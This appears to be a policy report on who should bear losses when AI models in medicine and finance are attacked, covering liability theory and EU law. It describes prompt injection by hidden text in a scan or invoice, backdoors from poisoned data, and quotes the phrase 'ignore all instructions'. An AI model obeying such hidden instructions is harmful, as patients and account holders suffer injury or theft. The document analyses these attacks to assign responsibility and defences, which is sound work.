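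### A fix that nobody pays for

Suppose a developer sells a diagnostic tool to 30 hospitals. It could spend $1 million to fix a weakness that will otherwise cost the hospitals $3 million in total, or $100,000 each. The fix would leave the developer and the hospitals $2 million better off together. But under the contract the hospitals bear the whole loss, so the developer would get nothing back for its spending. Economists call the hospitals' loss an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the developer's decision.

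The hospitals could offer to pay for the fix. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $33,333 to avoid a loss of $100,000. Two things can prevent such an agreement.

No single hospital would pay the full $1 million for a fix that saves it $100,000. Each may wait for the others to pay, because the developer will probably put the fix into every copy of the tool, so a hospital that contributes nothing still benefits.

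The hospitals may also doubt that the fix works. If they give it only a one in four chance of working, it is worth $25,000 to each of them, less than their share of the cost. The developer may know that the fix works but be unable to prove it. If the developer had to bear more than a third of the hospitals' losses, it would pay for the fix without being asked.

Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling them. The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a secure model costs $120 to supply and is worth $150 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $100 and is worth $110. If half the models on sale are secure and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay about $130. Developers then make $10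 on each secure model and $30 on each insecure one. Some drop the protection to earn more, and the price falls as buyers notice that fewer models are secure. Once fewer than a quarter are secure, the price is below $120 and developers lose money on every secure model they sell.

Testing helps buyers only if the test is good. FraudBench showed that a different test can reverse the ranking of models, so a hospital that asks a supplier for test results may still pay more for a model that is no safer.

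Security can also depend on organisations that have little to lose. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) argues that when a system is only as strong as its weakest part, everyone's safety depends on the party that gains least from security relative to its cost. Suppose ten clinics add notes to a shared set of records that an AI tool reads, and each would have to spend $20,000 a year to check its notes properly. If only nine do so, an attacker can get in through the tenth, and the other nine get very little for their combined $180,000. They would do better to pay for the tenth clinic's checks as well, at about $2,200 each.

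Varian also considered systems whose safety depends on everyone's total effort. One example is the search for flaws in a widely used model, since every hospital benefits when one reports a flaw. In such systems, the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work, and the others do none. A large hospital group might test the model thoroughly enough for its own purposes, but it would have no financial reason to look for a flaw that mainly affects children's hospitals.

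These arguments explain why companies might spend too little, but not by how much. Companies do have some reasons to invest, such as protecting their reputations and keeping large customers who insist on security. On Raff and colleagues' view, low spending on robust models can also be sensible when attacks are rare. The default settings that developers use provide more direct evidence. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the workshop found that many machine learning toolkits put processing speed and small performance gains ahead of security unless the developer changes the settings.

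### Why outsiders hesitate to test

Independent researchers could help buyers tell secure models from insecure ones, but testing someone else's system can get them into legal trouble. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, might apply to attacks on models. Courts disagreed about how broadly to read the law, so researchers could not be sure which tests were legal.

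In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people who are allowed to see information on a computer do not violate the act's ban on exceeding authorized access merely by using that information for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. These changes made testing legally safer for researchers, but a company can still sue them for breach of contract or close their accounts.

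JPMorgan's terms ban automated tools, including AI agents, designed to get around any restriction on access to the bank's systems. This rule against criminals is unlikely to deter a thief, but it can also affect researchers. Testing whether an agent could get past the bank's controls requires such a tool, and a researcher who used one without permission would break the terms.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of lawsuits and account bans discourages useful research on AI systems. They want developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Some developers already invite outside testing, but a company that chooses its own testers can exclude those it expects to be most critical.

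Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because a published attack can help criminals, especially while the flaw remains unfixed. The workshop's participants suggested adapting the system that software companies use, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to respond before publishing. If nobody can fix the flaw, however, waiting may only keep hospitals and banks from learning that they should use the model for fewer tasks.

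## Who should answer for a failure, the developer or the deployer?

Contracts often determine who pays for the losses from an attack, but they can leave a rural clinic or a bank customer with a loss it could not have prevented. Whether that is fair depends on what makes a party responsible for a harm. Responsibility can mean deserving blame, owing the victim an explanation or owing the victim money, and a party may owe money without deserving blame.

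### Four grounds for responsibility

One common way to assign responsibility is to hold each party responsible for the harm it could have prevented. The developer controls the training data and the design, while the deployer controls what the model reads and what it can do without a person's approval.

Responsibility should also depend on what each party knew or should have known about the danger. Developers usually know more about a model's weaknesses, and hospitals know more about how their staff use it. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could escape responsibility by never testing its product.

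Benefit is one ground for assigning responsibility, since people who profit from a risky activity arguably ought to bear its losses too. But it rarely singles out one party, because the developer earns fees, the hospital saves staff time and patients may get faster diagnoses. The last ground is ability to pay. A large company can absorb or insure against a loss that would ruin a patient. But if wealth alone were enough, any rich stranger could be held liable, so ability to pay can only help to choose among parties who already have some other connection to the harm.

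The party with the most control over how an AI system is used often isn't the one with the most knowledge or money. Suppose a small clinic lets an AI tool clear scans that no doctor has seen, and the tool's wealthy developer knows that hidden text can fool it. The clinic controls how it uses the tool, but the developer knows about the weakness and has the money to pay for any harm. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to end users who cannot fully assess the risks, which gives control to people who lack the knowledge to use it well.

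Separating blame from compensation makes the conflict easier to resolve. Blame is hard to justify when someone lacked control or could not have known of the danger. Compensation can also depend on who benefited and who is able to pay.

### How much care is enough?

Nobody can take every precaution, so a party that failed to prevent an attack has not necessarily been careless. The best-known test comes from an American judge, Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew mishandled its mooring lines. It hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, who could have called for help, had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

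B < P × L

Suppose a hospital could install a security update for $20,000 in staff time. Without it, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cause $3 million of harm. The expected harm (P × L) is $60,000 a year, which is more than the update costs, so a hospital that doesn't install it is negligent.

Precautions seldom remove the whole risk, so the comparison should use only the amount by which they lower the probability of harm. If the update lowers the chance of a successful attack from 2 to 1.2 per cent, it is worth 0.008 × $3 million, or $24,000. The hospital should still install it, but would not have to if it cost $30,000.

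Hand's L includes harm to everyone, not only the losses of the company that is deciding.

P is hard to estimate for attacks because it depends on what criminals choose to do, and they may adapt to the defence. It can also be unclear which precautions would work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) found that detectors did about as well as guessing when an attack misled a model about its situation without using telltale phrases such as "ignore all instructions". A developer cannot be negligent for leaving out a filter that nobody knows how to build, but it may be negligent for giving the model too much access, or for selling it for a task where one hidden instruction could kill someone.

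Another objection is that this rule is unfair. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 and would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a death, which the hospital values at $9 million. The expected loss, P × L, is only $90,000, so the hospital is allowed to skip the precaution. If a patient then dies, the family gets nothing, although the hospital saved money by taking the risk. Under strict liability, where a party pays for harm even if it was careful, the hospital would probably make the same choice but have to compensate the family.

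### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Hand's formula applies to one party at a time. To choose between parties, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose hidden text in scans endangers patients at 100 hospitals. For $500,000 a year, the developer could remove text from every image before the model reads it. Having staff inspect incoming scans would cost each hospital $40,000 a year, or $4 million in total, so the developer is the least-cost avoider.

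When a model makes payments, the deployer may be the one who should answer for a failure. A lender knows how much it normally pays a new supplier and could set a payment limit in an afternoon, whereas the developer would have to study every customer's business to do the same.

Often both parties could have prevented the harm. In the invented example below, an attack causes $100,000 of expected harm if neither party takes precautions. The developer's precaution costs $20,000 and the hospital's costs $30,000. The total cost is the remaining expected harm plus spending on precautions.

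| Who takes care | Either precaution is enough: remaining harm | Total cost | Both are needed: remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Hospital only | $10,000 | $40,000 | $65,000 | $95,000 |
| Both | $8,000 | $58,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |

If a precaution by either the developer or the deployer is enough, it is cheapest for the developer to act alone. But if neither acts, both fail Hand's test, and each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented most of the harm.

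If both precautions are needed, making one party pay for everything is a mistake. A hospital that never pays has no financial reason to take care, so the total cost would be $80,000 instead of $60,000. Dividing the loss among the careless parties works better. If the developer takes care and the hospital doesn't, the hospital must pay for the $60,000 of harm, so it would do better to spend $30,000 on its precaution. In the barge case, too, the owner had to bear part of the loss, although other people had set the barge adrift.

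### Does the attacker's crime excuse the others?

The attacker is usually the most to blame, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The developer and deployer might argue that only the criminal is responsible for a deliberate crime. American courts once accepted this argument more readily. In a 1910 Kentucky case, petrol that had leaked from a railway's tank car caught fire when a man struck a match. The court held that the railway would not be liable if he had started the fire on purpose, because it had no reason to expect that.

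Later courts were less forgiving when a party should have guarded against the crime. In 1970, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had reduced security while crime in the building was rising. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, states that a crime does not excuse someone whose conduct was negligent because of the risk of that crime.

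Foreseeing a crime has to mean more than knowing that criminals exist. Prompt injection meets this stricter standard because it ranks first on a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, published by the non-profit OWASP. A developer whose product reads outside documents therefore has good reason to expect it. An attack using a method that no researcher had described when the developer sold the model would be closer to the case of the man with the match.

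Even if a crime was foreseeable, courts may struggle to decide how much each party should pay. Suppose a court puts 80 per cent of the blame for a $1 million injury on an attacker nobody can find, and 10 per cent each on the developer and the hospital. If each pays only its own share, the patient receives $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full amount from either the developer or the hospital. The hospital might then pay $1 million for a tenth of the fault, especially if the developer is bankrupt. The first rule ties each party's payment to its control over the harm, while joint and several liability gives more weight to compensating the victim.

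### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Normally, he wrote, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

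Neither the developer nor the deployer can predict what a learning machine will do. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, and no expert is available to correct them. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame a programmer who had done everything possible. In his view, society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

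Matthias also considered the reply that manufacturers can measure how often a machine goes wrong, but he thought such statistics were no help because they cannot rule out any particular error. Hand's formula, however, requires only a probability. A barge owner can estimate the risk of an accident without knowing which tug will mishandle the lines, and a developer can know that some words will fool a model without knowing which ones. The developer can still decide whether to sell the model for diagnosis without a doctor. Matthias's argument is therefore weaker for known types of attack than for errors that nobody could have anticipated.

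Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

Kiener applies the same test to AI. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both the engineer and the owner have to answer for it. If someone dies, each is responsible for the whole death and can't use the other's involvement as an excuse.

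On this view, a developer could not refuse to explain a failure by pointing to the hospital or the attacker. But Kiener addresses who owes an explanation, not how a developer and a hospital should split the costs. *Find the Gap* also describes a practical difficulty, the problem of "many hands". People harmed by a large organisation's system can rarely call to account the individuals who build and run it.

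Other philosophers question whether a responsibility gap would be so bad. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that it is a serious problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps because a machine can spare people from making tragic choices. This argument might apply to a program that decides which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, but it is much less persuasive when a criminal has fooled the program and someone could have prevented the attack.

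*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes assigning responsibility to those who design or use a system. This avoids having to find a culprit after each accident, but someone still has to decide how to divide the responsibility.

### Which attacks lead to liability?

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) examines how American law might treat several attacks. It considers the attacker first.

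| Attack | Area of law | Is the attacker liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a model while someone downloads it | Hacking | Yes, fairly clearly |
| Poisoning medical data so that patients get wrong doses | Hacking | Plausibly |
| Altering a cheque so that a bank's model reads a higher amount | Hacking, fraud | Possibly for hacking; prosecutors would also charge fraud |
| Reconstructing private training data | Copyright | Unlikely if the data are facts, more likely for images or audio |
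| Copying a model by querying it | Copyright | Unlikely, because the copy's code will differ |

The dosage example came from an experiment in which poisoning changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359 per cent. The law is less clear for systems that are meant to learn from the public, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is hard to tell when an ordinary input becomes a malicious one. Siva Kumar and colleagues also noted that some courts treated breaking a website's terms of service as unauthorised access. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren* has since weakened that interpretation.

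It was even less clear whether the maker of a fooled product would be liable. Courts had generally not held software companies liable for attacks on their products, and they had no industry standard for protecting models by which to judge whether a developer had been careless. Products also combine parts from many sources. In one example, a drone manufacturer takes a model from academic researchers, adapts it to another toolkit and runs it on a commercial cloud service. If the drone is fooled and injures someone, it may be impossible to tell which part failed. Siva Kumar and colleagues therefore urged researchers to develop benchmarks for defences and to design systems that keep the records investigators would need.

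Developers can be held liable even if their industry has no standard. In another of Hand's cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Courts have had few chances to apply that reasoning to AI. According to Musser and colleagues, almost no cases had produced a clear ruling on liability for security failings, even for ordinary software. Some claims fail because the company owed the victim no legal duty or had disclaimed its warranties, and others because negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. The participants in the 2022 workshop thought the law was too immature for comprehensive new legislation on liability. They wanted government agencies to clarify how existing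 security rules apply to AI and to set minimum standards. This seems more promising than waiting for the courts, since cases that end without a ruling don't create standards.

### Dividing the work

In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) divide the work of defence among professions. Network security staff protect the connection between a camera and the model, operations staff test the sensors, and data scientists look for weaknesses in the model itself. They consider a backdoor planted before installation especially hard to address, because engineers who receive a finished model can do little except test it extensively. Their scheme could help a hospital assign jobs to its staff, but it leaves out poisoning and does not say which company should pay when a defence fails.

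Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a 2026 opinion piece from a security company, proposes dividing duties between companies. It reports that the security company's researchers found flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Some flaws let outsiders steal data or plant false information in an AI system's memory. AI vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. Many classed prompt injection as "out of scope", meaning their security programmes did not cover it.

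The piece recommends dividing responsibility as cloud computing does, where the provider secures the buildings and hardware and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The AI vendor would have most of the responsibility for a ready-made chatbot, while the vendor and the customer would share responsibility for AI browsers and plug-ins. An organisation that builds its own agent would be responsible for the agent's design, but the model's provider would still be responsible for the model.

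The vendors' replies may not be typical. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36 per cent of vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI security in their policies. It also found that 71 per cent treated prompt injection as in scope, but that figure presumably covers only policies that address the subject, since so few mention AI security. More vendors therefore seem to say nothing about AI flaws than to refuse reports of them.

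The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, published in May 2026 by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is more detailed. It breaks a system into components and assigns one accountable party to each. In one example, a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model's provider answers for the model's weakness and for documenting it. The cloud provider answers for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer answers for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deployer answers for deciding which data the chatbot could reach.

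This could speed up repairs, because each company would know what it has to fix. It does not divide the victim's loss among the four, and CoSAI expressly leaves liability to regulation, contracts and company policy. The industry also has an interest in who is held responsible. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. Including users is reasonable where they have real choices, but it could become a way to blame them for weaknesses they cannot see.

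### An instruction hidden in a scan

Suppose a patient brings a scan from an outside clinic. Faint text in the image tells the hospital's AI tool to report a healthy liver, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for six months.

Knowledge and cost are both reasons to blame the developer, since Clusmann and colleagues published this attack in 2025 and a developer can add protection for all its customers at once. Control is divided, because the hospital decided whether a radiologist would also read the scan. The hospital deserves much of the blame if it relied only on a tool that the developer had sold as a second opinion, but it has a good defence if the developer advertised the tool as safe to use alone. The developer and the hospital both gained from the tool, so benefit does not help to choose between them.

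Under CoSAI's scheme for ready-made software, the customer is accountable for data that its users enter, and the application's developer is accountable for documents that the system retrieves. The hospital would therefore be accountable if a nurse uploaded the scan, and the developer if the tool fetched the same scan from an archive. This difference has little to do with who could have detected the hidden text.

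### A poisoned public dataset

Suppose volunteers publish a free collection of medical images, and an attacker adds images designed to create a backdoor. A developer trains a diagnostic tool on the collection, and hospitals buy the tool. Later, the attacker uses the backdoor's trigger to hide tumours from it.

The hospitals are the easiest to excuse, because they did not choose the data and ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. The volunteers may be the ones who could prevent the harm with the least work, since they could check each contribution once, while every developer who uses the collection would have to repeat the check. But they earn nothing from the tool and could not pay for the injuries. If they were liable, they would probably stop publishing the collection, and medical research would lose a useful resource.

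Benefit and ability to pay are both reasons to hold the developer responsible. It also chose the data, and CoSAI expects model providers to verify their sources. Whether it was negligent depends on what a reasonable check would have found. If the collection's website had warned of suspicious contributions, the developer would probably be negligent under Hand's formula. If no affordable test could have found the backdoor, the developer was not careless, and a negligence rule would leave injured patients with the loss. The argument for strict liability is stronger here than in the other three cases. Under that rule, the developer could spread the cost over its sales and would have a reason to pay volunteers to check the data.

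### A hospital that skipped an update

A developer finds a flaw, releases a fix and warns its customers. One hospital postpones the update for eight months, and an attacker then uses the flaw to falsify diagnoses. On the earlier figures, the hospital could have spent $20,000 to avoid $60,000 of expected harm. It controlled the system, had been warned about this flaw, and could have installed the update at least as cheaply as anyone else. The attacker's crime doesn't excuse the hospital, because the update was meant to prevent it.

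The answer changes if the update would make the tool less accurate. Suppose the update would make the tool miss 20 more cancers a year among ordinary patients, and that without the update there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would hide 100 cancers. The update would cause 20 missed cancers a year to prevent an average of two. The hospital would be right to refuse it, although it should still look for another way to reduce the risk.

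The developer's warning also matters, because a hospital told that the update contained "minor improvements" had no reason to hurry. If the hospital is small and poor, ability to pay conflicts with the other grounds for assigning responsibility. The hospital's lack of money may justify public help with updates, but it is a weak reason to make a developer pay when it did what it should.

### A lender that connected a model to payments without limits

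A lender lets an AI agent read and pay invoices without limiting the amount or requiring approval. A hidden instruction in one invoice makes the agent send $4 million to a thief overnight.

Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance of this each year, and a $10,000 limit, with staff approval for anything larger, would have cost $15,000 a year. The limit would have reduced the expected annual loss by 0.01 × $3.99 million, or $39,900, which is more than it would have cost. The lender was therefore negligent even if nobody could have made the model immune to prompt injection. CoSAI describes a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. That was mostly embarrassing because the chatbot could not hand over the car, whereas the lender's agent could hand over the money.

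The developer may share the responsibility. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a different case, in which an agent publishes a personal attack on someone without human review. It argues that the person running an agent is more liable if they knowingly gave it a lot of freedom or carried on despite signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on the developer if its system let an agent publish such an attack without detailed permissions or a chance for a person to review the text. By the same reasoning, the lender deserves most of the blame if it switched off a payment limit. The developer deserves more if the product had no such limit, or if its default settings allowed unlimited payments and the manual did not mention the danger.

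CoSAI also gives the companies that build an agent more responsibility as the agent becomes more independent, though the deployer remains accountable for setting its boundaries. This works only if the deployer can tell how independent the agent is. A large bank could test the agent's independence before connecting it to real accounts, but a small lender may have to rely on the developer's description.

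If the stolen money belonged to the lender, it is fairly clear that the lender should bear most of the loss, because it had more control over the agent. If the money came from customers' accounts, the lender should repay them first and argue with the developer afterwards. The customers did not choose the agent, could not limit its access and are the least able to find out what went wrong.

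## What does the law say about attacks in medicine and finance?

In the European Union, a patient injured by a manipulated medical AI tool has a much stronger claim against its developer than a borrower wrongly refused credit by a manipulated model. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The United States has no federal equivalent, so liability there depends on a mixture of medical device rules, state injury law and payment law.

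### Software as a product

The directive replaces a law from 1985. As first published, it covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law still covered those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the new law's date to 8 December. Member states have to write the rules into their own law, and no court has applied them yet.

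A diagnostic tool that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 law, which did not mention software. That can change if the developer later modifies the tool substantially, because the new directive then treats it as a new product. A model that changes substantially through its own continuous learning also counts as modified, according to recital 40 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law).

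Under Article 4 of the directive, software is a product whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, as the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice could not claim under product liability law. If a prompt injection made a chatbot recommend a dangerous drug, its developer might argue that the advice was only information too. The patient could answer that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. The patient's reading seems better, since the directive expressly covers AI systems.

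A hospital that only uses a tool is not liable under the directive, but it may be liable for negligence under national law. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, and it can become one if it substantially modifies someone else's.

The volunteers in the earlier example of a poisoned image collection would not be liable under the directive. It exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, and a collection of images is not software anyway. The company that trained a commercial tool on the images could still be liable if the images made the tool defective.

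### When is a model that can be fooled defective?

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, relevant cybersecurity requirements, the product's ability to keep learning and any reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 32 adds that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

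A model is not automatically defective because somebody can fool it. No widely used model comes with a proof that it will withstand attacks, so a developer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect one. A patient could reply that people are at least entitled to expect a cancer-screening tool not to follow instructions hidden in the corner of a scan. Mentioning the danger in the manual would not settle the matter, because under recital 31 a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The patient also could not win just by pointing to a competitor's safer model or a later update.

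In a 2015 ruling that could help patients, the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a series with a known risk of failure could count as defective even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular device. Recital 30 of the directive now includes this principle. Copies of an AI model are more alike than pacemakers, so a successful claim over one copy should make later claims easier.

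It would still be hard for a patient to show why a model failed. Articles 9 and 10 give some help:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court has to presume that the product was defective.
- The court also has to presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
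- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If a patient sues only the developer, but the hospital has the most important evidence, such as the scan with the hidden text, national law decides whether the hospital has to hand it over, because the directive does not cover this.

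### Can the developer blame someone else?

Under Article 13, a developer's liability to the patient is not reduced when a third party helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability (Recital 55). In the earlier example of a $1 million injury, the patient could end up with only $200,000 because nobody could find the attacker. The directive would let the patient collect the full amount from the developer if the tool was defective. But the attack does not prove that the tool was defective, and a developer whose product was as safe as people could expect owes nothing.

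A patient's own carelessness can reduce their compensation. For example, someone who ignored security updates for a home glucose monitor might receive less, or nothing, if an update would have prevented the injury.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of security updates that it could have supplied. So although the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, a developer that stops maintaining a tool may have to pay compensation when criminals find a new way to fool it.

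Recital 51 makes an exception where the owner fails to install an update that the developer supplied. This may not protect the developer in the earlier case, where the hospital postponed an update for eight months. If the flaw was in the tool from the start, the developer cannot claim that the defect arose later, and Article 13 prevents it from using the hospital's omission to reduce what it owes the patient. It would probably have to pay and then try to recover some or all of the money from the hospital under national law. This protects the patient, but the developer bears the risk that the hospital cannot pay, even though the hospital was the careless party.

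Article 15 prohibits contracts from limiting what an injured person may claim and stops national governments from setting a ceiling on liability. If a hospital signs a contract that caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, an injured patient could still collect in full from the developer, but the hospital could recover its own losses only up to the cap. A larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to pass its losses back to that company, but the patient can still claim from either one.

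### Flaws that nobody could have found

A developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot use not having read the research as a defence. Knowledge that appeared after the sale also counts if the developer still controlled the product at that time, for example because it could still send updates.

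This defence would be weak for hidden text in scans, because that attack has been published, and stronger for an attack that no researcher had described. Backdoors are harder to classify because researchers have known about them for years, but nobody can test for every trigger. A developer would argue that nobody could have discovered this particular backdoor, and a patient would argue that the developer knew public data could contain backdoors.

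If courts accept the developer's argument, patients injured through poisoned data could receive no compensation, even though this is where strict liability could help most. Article 18 of the directive lets member states remove the defence for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it, and medical AI would be an obvious candidate.

### Patients and borrowers

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Recital 24 excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The table applies these rules to some of the attacks described earlier.

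| Who is harmed | Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient whose cancer a manipulated scan hid | Injury, treatment costs, lost wages | Yes, if the tool was defective |
| Hospital that has to repeat hundreds of scans | Staff time | No |
| Applicant whom a manipulated model refused | Higher interest from another lender | No |
| Lender whose model approved bad borrowers | Unpaid loans | No |
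| Customer whose AI agent paid a thief | The stolen money | No |
| Customer whose AI agent deleted her family photographs | Cost of recovering them | Yes, if the agent was defective |

Whether someone can claim lost income under the directive depends on how they lost it. If a missed cancer keeps somebody off work, they can claim their lost wages because the loss follows from an injury. But if an attack on a bank's model freezes a self-employed driver's account and he cannot buy fuel for a month, he cannot claim the income he loses.

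This is defensible for lenders because they can test a model before buying it, negotiate the contract and spread losses across thousands of loans. An applicant who is refused a loan can do none of these things and usually has no contract with the developer.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, and the customer bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Data protection law can help people whose records criminals steal or alter. After hackers stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an organisation has to prove its security was appropriate and cannot escape liability merely because a criminal broke in. The court also ruled that a well-founded fear that stolen data will be misused can be enough for compensation.

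A week earlier, the court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. People then have additional rights, including the right to contest the result. An applicant could use those rights to have a false refusal corrected, but would first have to suspect that something went wrong.

### The AI Act's security duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should guard against. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, as well as most medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. People try to fool fraud detectors every day, but the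 Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no minimum score. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify legal shortcomings in the article and try to connect its terms with those used in machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for both accidental changes, such as a different mix of patients, and deliberate attacks, but Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. A developer that tested its model only on noisy scans might therefore believe it had shown robustness in the researchers' sense, even though it had not tested the model against attacks.

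Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply to credit and insurance models from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

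The postponement also weakens patients' claims for compensation. A court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule, but Article 15 does not apply until August 2028. Until then, a patient would have to rely on the EU's medical device regulation, which requires software makers to consider information security but does not mention adversarial examples.

Even those dates may not apply to medicine. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device regulations, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). Germany's TÜV association warned in a press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members test and certify products and could lose work as a result, but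 the possibility is real.

Deployers also have duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary says they must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The logs could help an injured patient, but a cancer missed because of a manipulated scan may not be discovered for more than six months.

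The deployer's duty over input data is narrow. According to activeMind.legal's account of the text, deployers must ensure that the data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital could meet that standard by using the tool on the right kind of patient, without ever checking whether an outside scan contained hidden text.

Banks and insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using AI for credit checks or for health and life insurance, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, and the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A lender could use the assessment to check whether attacks would cause more wrongful refusals in some groups than in others. A hospital buying an AI-based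 device to read scans would not have to do an assessment, because the duty does not cover AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product.

### Reporting an attack

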